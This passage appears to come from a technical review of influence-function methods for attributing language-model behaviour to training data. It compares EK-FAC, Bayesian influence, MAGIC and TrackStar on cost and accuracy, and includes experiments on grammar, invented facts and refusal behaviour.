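Most of the remaining error grows with the learning rate and with the number of steps between the removal and the end of training, which is similar to what Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues had found when nearly identical runs diverged. The team also derived a formula that predicts which examples have large errors, using one extra Hessian-vector product (HVP) per step and no retraining. Its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true size of the error on the two MNIST networks.

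Deng and colleagues attribute the remaining error to the first-order expansion, but their estimate also replaces the Hessian with the empirical Fisher, and their comparison does not separate the two effects. MAGIC also uses a first-order expansion and reached 0.96 with exact derivatives. This hints that replacing the Hessian may cause a good part of the error, though the tasks differ. The runs were also very short. By the listed settings, none of those in the table lasted 100 steps, while pretraining takes many thousands.

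Their practical advice is about choosing training data during a run. At each step, the program draws a batch of candidates, estimates how much each would lower the validation loss $K$ steps later, and trains on the best ones. A larger $K$ captures more of an example's effect but accumulates more error. On MNIST, the best $K$ was 5 at a learning rate of 0.01, 10 at 0.001 and 25 at 0.0001. The best $K$ at 0.0001 may be higher, since 25 was the largest value tried. In all four settings, selecting data this way with a small or moderate $K$ matched or beat scoring the data over a complete run and then retraining.

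### Influence as a covariance

Kreer and colleagues replace the single trained model with a cloud of models around it. A parameter vector $w$ appears in the cloud with probability proportional to

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i \ell_i(w) - \frac{\gamma}{2}\lVert w-w^\star\rVert^2\Big),$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on training example $i$, $w^\star$ is the trained model, and $\gamma$ controls how tightly the cloud stays around it. Giving example $i$ extra weight makes parameters with a high $\ell_i$ rarer. Differentiating the average query loss $\phi$ with respect to that weight gives $-\mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i,\phi)$, the Bayesian influence function. If the two losses rise and fall together across the cloud, more weight on the example lowers the query loss.

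The covariance contains the inverse Hessian implicitly. Suppose the summed loss has curvature 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, $\gamma$ is 0.1, and both gradients are $(1,1)$. If the losses are linear across the cloud and the cloud is Gaussian, its variance is 1/10.1 in the first direction and 1/0.2 in the second. The covariance is then $0.1 + 5.0 = 5.1$, which equals the damped influence score from the earlier example, with $\gamma$ as the damping. For curved losses, the covariance also includes higher-order terms that the classical formula omits. The paper acknowledges that the Gaussian argument fails for neural networks, so the connection is only a motivation there.

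To draw from the cloud, the program runs stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, which is SGD with added noise:

1. Start several independent chains at $w^\star$.
2. At each step, update the parameters by
$$w \leftarrow w - \frac{s}{2}\Big(\frac{n\beta}{m}\sum_{k\in\text{batch}}\nabla\ell_k(w) + \gamma(w-w^\star)\Big) + \text{Gaussian noise of variance } s,$$
where $s$ is the step size, $m$ the batch size, and $n\beta$ a setting that stands for the effective size of the training set.
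3. Run every candidate training example and every query forward through the model at the new parameters, and record the losses.
4. After the last step, compute the covariance between each candidate's losses and each query's losses.

The method works for any differentiable network and doesn't need gradients for individual examples. It also gives the influence of every training token on every query token with little extra computation. In principle, more draws bring the estimate closer to the right answer, but there is no guarantee that the sampler covers the cloud of parameters around a real network. The settings $\gamma$ and $n\beta$ also partly define the quantity being estimated, and there is no good rule for choosing them. In the paper's experiments, $\gamma$ ranges from 300 to 50,000.

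On ResNet-9, with 2 million parameters, the method's LDS was about the same as EK-FAC's. It was slightly higher when the retraining subsets were small and slightly lower when they were large, but the LDS varied so much between random seeds that these differences mean little. EK-FAC was five times faster.

On the language model Pythia-14M, fine-tuned on 4,096 Wikipedia sequences, the Bayesian method reached an LDS of 0.110 after a wide search over settings, compared with 0.221 for EK-FAC and 0.198 for plain gradient dot products. Kreer and colleagues attribute the low score to the sampler. Another possible cause is that most of their language experiments varied only the attention weights, although fine-tuning changed every weight.

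### The price next to EK-FAC

Kreer and colleagues report that their method was about 100 times faster than EK-FAC on the largest Pythia models they timed. In that benchmark, they scored 400 sequences for 18 queries, used 2,000 draws, and did not test accuracy. For EK-FAC, they first fitted the factors to a million sequences, ten times as many as Ruis and colleagues used. They ran this fit in a mode that saves memory by moving some work to the CPU.

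The table gives the number of passes for that benchmark and for the earlier search of 5 million documents with 80 queries. One unit is a forward and backward pass on one sequence, and a forward pass alone counts as a third of a unit. The count excludes the eigenvector calculations, which are slow for wide layers.

| Method | 400 candidates, 18 queries | 5 million candidates, 80 queries |
|---|---|---|
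| EK-FAC, fitted to 100,000 sequences | 0.2 million | 5.2 million |
| EK-FAC, fitted to 1 million sequences | 2.0 million | 7.0 million |
| SOURCE, six checkpoints, 100,000 sequences each | 1.2 million | 31 million |
| Bayesian influence, 2,000 draws | 0.34 million | 3.3 billion |

The difference in passes accounts for only about a sixfold gap in the benchmark, and a smaller fitting sample would reverse that gap. Bayesian influence makes sense for a few hundred candidates, for token-by-token questions, or for layers that EK-FAC does not cover. Searching a corpus with it takes hundreds of times more computation, and the one language-model test gives no reason to expect better scores.

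If the developer saved checkpoints, SOURCE is worth its extra passes for a model that stopped training early or trained in several stages. Its advantage is smaller for a model trained on one dataset until the loss levels off, and the same computing time might be better used on a more accurate solver.

MAGIC is the most accurate choice for explaining one particular training run, but each backward step through training involves an HVP, so a single query takes two to five times as much computation as the run itself. A handful of queries is feasible for a fine-tuning run of 12,000 passes (4,000 sequences for three epochs), but for a pretraining run, even one query would take at least twice the computation of pretraining.

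## How well do these approximations work on language models?

When researchers train a language model with and without known text, that text usually gets higher influence scores than the rest of the corpus, and deleting the sentences that EK-FAC selects can badly damage a specific skill. But most of the top results for a factual question do not state the fact, and in some fine-tuning experiments, examples with high influence scores mattered no more than random ones. Some of these failures come from the loss function or from averaging over tokens, so a better approximation of the inverse Hessian would not fix them.

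### Why ground truth is scarce

The direct test of an influence score is to retrain the model on different data, but this takes too much compute to do repeatedly for a large model. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* used about 5,700 GPU-hours to train 275 models with 67 million parameters each. Training the same number of 7-billion-parameter models would take roughly half a million GPU-hours, even on the same small corpus. Researchers therefore use three substitutes.

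| Substitute | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on invented facts | Whether a method finds the documents that state a fact, since the model has no other source for it | Whether the method works in pretraining, where many texts may support each fact |
| Training small models with and without known data | Whether the data caused a behavior, and whether a method finds that data | Whether large models learn in the same way |
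| Agreement with a costlier approximation | How much accuracy a cheaper method loses relative to the costlier one | Whether the costlier one is right |

The comparison of EK-FAC with LiSSA by Grosse and colleagues is an example of the third.

The evidence on whether results from small models carry over to larger ones is mixed. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* cites a finding by Khaddaj and coauthors that training data affects small and large models in correlated ways. It also cites Grosse and colleagues' finding that the influential text for larger models shares fewer words with the query.

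### Training with and without known text

Sindlinger and colleagues chose a property of text, such as a grammatical construction or a fact, and tested whether influence scores could find the sentences that taught it:

1. Find the training sentences that have the property and set them aside.
2. Train one GPT-2 model on the whole corpus and another on the corpus without those sentences.
3. Keep only the test questions that the first model gets right and the second gets wrong.
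4. Score about 5 million training sentences for each question, and count how many of the top ten have the property.

The corpora ranged from 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. Each grammar question was a pair of sentences that differ in one respect, such as "The boy hurt himself" and "The boy hurt herself". A training sentence's score was its influence on the correct sentence minus its influence on the incorrect one.

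The team compared K-FAC, TrackStar and gradient similarity, which uses no curvature. All three used compressed gradients scaled to unit length, and the baseline was BM25, a keyword-search formula. The table gives results for the largest models.

| Property | Best influence method | Share of top ten with the property | BM25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "There are few cars" | K-FAC | up to 86% | lower |
| Words that need a negation, such as "anymore" | K-FAC | up to 51% | lower |
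| Word order in questions | K-FAC | up to 51% | about equal |
| Reflexive pronouns | K-FAC | 30% | 100% |
| Facts, mixed text | TrackStar | up to 35% | lower |
| Facts, Wikipedia | TrackStar | up to 26% | lower |

Gradient similarity was consistently the weakest of the three influence methods, and K-FAC came close to TrackStar on facts. BM25's perfect result on reflexives is weak evidence about keyword search in general, because the two sentences in a pair differ only in the pronoun, so subtracting their scores amounts to searching for the word "himself".

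Many of the sentences without the property were still relevant. For example, "The boy hurt his knee" could help a model learn "The boy hurt himself". For facts, 66% of K-FAC's top ten sentences for the Wikipedia model mentioned only one of the two names in the fact, and 19% mentioned both. Some of the sentences with one name may still have mattered, because facts were hard to isolate. Filtering out the supporting sentences lowered accuracy only slightly, from 20.5% to 17.3%, on the 3,221 facts that Wikipedia supported. Only 261 of those facts passed the third step.

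The subtraction also requires a known wrong answer, which someone tracing a real output may not have. Ranking by the correct sentence alone worked about as well for the "there" sentences, questions and facts, but not for reflexives or words that need a negation. The team trained one model per setting, so random variation between training runs could account for some of the differences.

### Deleting the sentences that EK-FAC selects

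Sindlinger and colleagues tested whether a method finds sentences that people consider relevant, while *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* tested whether the selected sentences affect the model. Its team used EK-FAC scores from its five Wikipedia models to rank the training sentences for each of 15 grammatical phenomena. Hand-written filters removed sentences that contain the phenomenon. The team then deleted the 60,000 most influential remaining sentences, about 2.5% of the corpus, and retrained with the same initialization and data order.

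For all 15 phenomena and all five models, deleting these sentences lowered accuracy more than deleting random sentences of similar length and word frequency. The extra drop ranged from 3 to 44 percentage points, with a median of about 12. The table shows some of the results as percentages, averaged over the five models.

| Phenomenon | Full corpus | Without random sentences | Without BM25's choice | Without EK-FAC's choice |
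|---|---|---|---|---|
| Singular and plural verbs | 92.6 | 93.1 | 93.0 | 89.9 |
| Which noun a reflexive refers to | 77.4 | 77.9 | 77.3 | 61.7 |
| "Only" with words such as "ever" | 81.9 | 83.9 | 82.4 | 42.0 |
| "More than" and "at least" | 74.6 | 72.5 | 74.3 | 40.1 |
| "It's herself who Karen criticized" | 55.4 | 50.7 | 58.7 | 6.3 |

Deleting the 60,000 sentences that shared the most vocabulary with the queries changed accuracy by more than five points for only one phenomenon. EK-FAC's choices were also specific to each phenomenon. Deleting the sentences it selected for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on that phenomenon by a median of 11.4 points and on the others by 0.3.

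The ranking was also informative within the top 60,000 sentences. For agreement between determiners and nouns ("this store", "these stores"), deleting only the top 20,000 caused an extra drop of 5.4 points, more than half of the 8.6-point extra drop from deleting all 60,000.

The largest drops are harder to interpret. Guessing would give 50%, so at 6.3% accuracy the retrained models almost always preferred the ungrammatical sentence. The team acknowledges that, where the original model was weak, deletion may only shift its preferences among the test's sentence templates. The held-out test pairs came from the same templates as the queries. The experiment also had no gradient-similarity baseline, so it supports EK-FAC scores as a whole but does not show how much the curvature contributed.

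### When influential examples do not matter

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, reached a much more negative conclusion. They tested influence functions on several tasks and found that the scores did poorly in most settings. They gave three explanations:

- Estimating the iHVP for a model this large inevitably introduces errors.
- Fine-tuning may not have converged.
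- Influence functions measure changes in parameters, which need not correspond to changes in behavior. Li and colleagues consider this the most fundamental problem.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* tested EK-FAC on four fine-tuned models with 1 to 7 billion parameters. It used EK-FAC to select the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples predicted to most affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions, then retrained the models with those examples deleted or given double weight. The effects were unstable, often no better than doing the same to random examples, and sometimes opposite to the prediction. Using other weights did not help.

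The team then kept the instructions in the selected examples but rewrote the responses so that they either declined or answered. This changed the models' behavior in the intended direction, and by much more than rewriting random examples did.

A second experiment on refusing harmful requests, using the 7-billion-parameter model, had similar results. The ordinary fine-tuned model scored 0.792 on a set of harmful jailbreak prompts, where higher is safer. Doubling the weight of the examples that supposedly encourage refusal gave 0.779. Rewriting their responses as refusals gave 0.880, while doing the same to random examples gave 0.795. The advantage over random examples was less consistent when the rewritten responses complied with harmful requests. On the same prompts, the score fell to 0.334 with the supposedly helpful examples and to 0.346 with random ones.

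The influence formula predicts the effect of changing an example's weight, but rewriting an example changes its gradient, so the success of rewriting does not confirm the formula. It does show that the ranking finds instructions where a different response would make a difference. This helps developers repair datasets, but it does not answer Li and colleagues' objection that the scores fail to predict the effect of reweighting.

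Deleting 2.5% of the data had large effects in the grammar study and no reliable effect in the fine-tuning study. One possible reason is that the grammar models learned everything from the corpus under study, whereas a fine-tuned model may have learned during pretraining when to decline. The remaining fine-tuning examples may also make up for the deleted ones. Neither study tests these explanations.

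### Invented facts and diluted scores

In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of such failures by changing one property of the training data at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B with LoRA adapters on invented facts. One task taught functions that always return a fixed value, and the other taught rules for sorting objects into queues. They varied the number of documents stating each fact from 1 to 50, and sometimes added an equal number of distractors, which copy the format of the queries but concern an unrelated function.

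Recall is the share of a fact's $N$ supporting documents that appear among the $N$ highest-scoring documents. On the function task, TRAK's recall fell from about 0.9 with one document per fact to below 0.1 with 50, and EK-FAC's fell from 0.70 to 0.45. Distractors reduced TRAK's recall to about zero. Every other gradient-based method stayed below 0.35, and on the sorting task none exceeded 0.32. BM25 did well throughout because the function names and rule words are distinctive.

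To find out why, Yu and colleagues split the scores by token and found that the evidence in a document was concentrated in a few tokens, while the document's score averages over all of them. Suppose four tokens in a 100-token document each contribute 15 to the total, and the other 96 each contribute a random amount of about 5 in either direction. The signal adds up to 60 and the noise typically to about 49, so many irrelevant documents will outrank this one.

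Cross-entropy makes the problem worse. If the model gives the correct token probability $p$, then

$$\nabla(-\log p) = (1-p)\,\nabla\!\left(-\log\frac{p}{1-p}\right).$$

The factor $1-p$ shrinks the gradients of tokens that the model predicts confidently. At $p = 0.99$, a token's gradient is 1% of its log-odds gradient, compared with 50% at $p = 0.5$. After fine-tuning, the tokens that state a learned fact may be among those the model predicts most confidently.

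Yu and colleagues therefore kept the curvature estimate but made two other changes. They used the negative log-odds gradient on the right-hand side of the equation, and they averaged only the highest token scores in each document. The table shows recall for the plain gradient dot product on the function task with distractors and 50 documents per fact.

| Gradient | All tokens | Top 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
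| Cross-entropy | 0.01 | 0.30 |
| Negative log-odds | 0.35 | 1.00 |

The two changes together raised average recall across all tasks by 35 points for TrackStar and 72 points for the gradient dot product, with gains for four other methods falling in between.

These results weaken two of Li and colleagues' explanations, at least for this kind of task. The plain dot product went from almost no recall to perfect recall without any inverse, so errors in the iHVP were not the main obstacle. SOURCE, which does not assume that training converged, was one of the methods that stayed below 0.35. RepSim, which compares the model's internal states and which Yu and colleagues take from Li and colleagues, also did poorly throughout.

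But the modified score no longer estimates an influence function, because the model did not train on the log-odds loss. If 50 documents state a fact that the model already knows, deleting one of them should change little, so a low influence score for that document may be correct. The changes therefore needed a test with retraining. Yu and colleagues ran one on FTRACE-TREx, an existing benchmark of real facts, by deleting the highest-ranked documents, retraining, and measuring how far factual accuracy fell. A larger fall means that the method found documents that mattered more.

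| Method | Original score | Negative log-odds |
|---|---|---|
| TRAK | 8% | 40% |
| Gradient dot product | 7% | 23% |
| EK-FAC | 30% | 46% |

The figures are for the largest deletion. In the last column, the dot product and EK-FAC figures use only the top 10 tokens, which made little difference on this benchmark (at most six points either way). The best number of tokens differed between the two invented tasks, and a user without known answers cannot tune it.

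### Curvature against cheaper methods

FTRACE-TREx gives the clearest evidence that curvature helps on a language model. EK-FAC caused a 30% fall and the plain dot product a 7% fall, and the gap remained when both used the improved loss. Sindlinger and colleagues' comparison of K-FAC with gradient similarity also suggests that curvature helps. On the invented functions, both EK-FAC and the dot product reached nearly perfect recall after the two changes, so that task is too easy to distinguish them.

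Word search is a strong baseline when the query and the evidence share rare words, such as invented function names, but it is much weaker when they share only structure, as in the grammar experiments. For factual queries, influence scores often miss the text that states the answer. Sindlinger and colleagues cite an earlier result by Ruis and colleagues, whose EK-FAC search ranked a supporting document in its top 500 for only 30–55% of these queries.

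Schoenegger and Roth found little agreement between gradient-based scores and word overlap on their 35 fine-tuned models. Except for word overlap paired with text embeddings, methods from different families generally ordered two documents the same way less than 65% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. When they read the top results, the word-overlap method BM25 often seemed to match repeated instruction templates, while gradient methods grouped examples with similar formats or behavior, such as safety refusals and statements about the model's knowledge cutoff date.

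They advise against using a method from one family to preselect candidates for another. This is one more reason to doubt searches that run EK-FAC only on documents that pass a keyword filter.

### How much of the error comes from the inverse?

Experiments that change a single step can separate errors in the inverse from errors elsewhere. Sindlinger and colleagues ran such experiments for K-FAC and EK-FAC on their 5.6-billion-token model, with 500,000 candidate sentences for each grammatical property. They measured precision as the average share of the ten top-ranked sentences that have the property.

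| Version | Precision, damping 0.01 | Precision, damping 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| EK-FAC, then compression | 55.4% | 56.1% |
| K-FAC, then compression | 55.0% | 55.9% |
| K-FAC and compression in one step | 52.7% | 54.1% |

The one-step version takes less compute because it never builds the full rescaled gradient, but it has to damp the two K-FAC factors separately. Separate damping lowered the score by about two points, while correcting the eigenvalues raised it by less than half a point. The rankings from K-FAC and EK-FAC had correlations of at least 0.97. The team therefore used one-step K-FAC in its main experiments.

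The correction mattered more in Hong and colleagues' tests on small networks, probably because their metric, the linear datamodeling score, depends on the sizes of many influence scores and not only on which ten sentences rank highest. Scaling gradients to unit length also removes some of the differences in size.

The choice between the Fisher matrix and the empirical Fisher also made little difference. In a preliminary check for *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, on one phenomenon and one small model, their rankings had a correlation of 0.998. The rankings could diverge more where a model fits its data differently.

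Unit-length scaling also causes errors. Among K-FAC's top ten sentences for Wikipedia facts, 22% were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Sindlinger and colleagues attribute this to the scaling, which gives a single name great weight in a very short text. Chang and colleagues had found that long, irrelevant passages rank highest without scaling. A more accurate inverse Hessian would not remove either bias.

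The largest unexplained difference is between two ways of applying the same kind of curvature. Sindlinger and colleagues compared their compressed scores with query batching, which keeps training gradients at full size and compresses each query to rank 32. The rank correlations were only 0.20 to 0.75, although precision differed by at most six points. The test used 16 query pairs per property and did not separately measure the errors from compressing the queries and from randomly projecting the training gradients. Rank correlation also includes the many sentences with scores near zero, whose order is mostly noise, so two searches can rank the same kind of sentence highly but return different lists.
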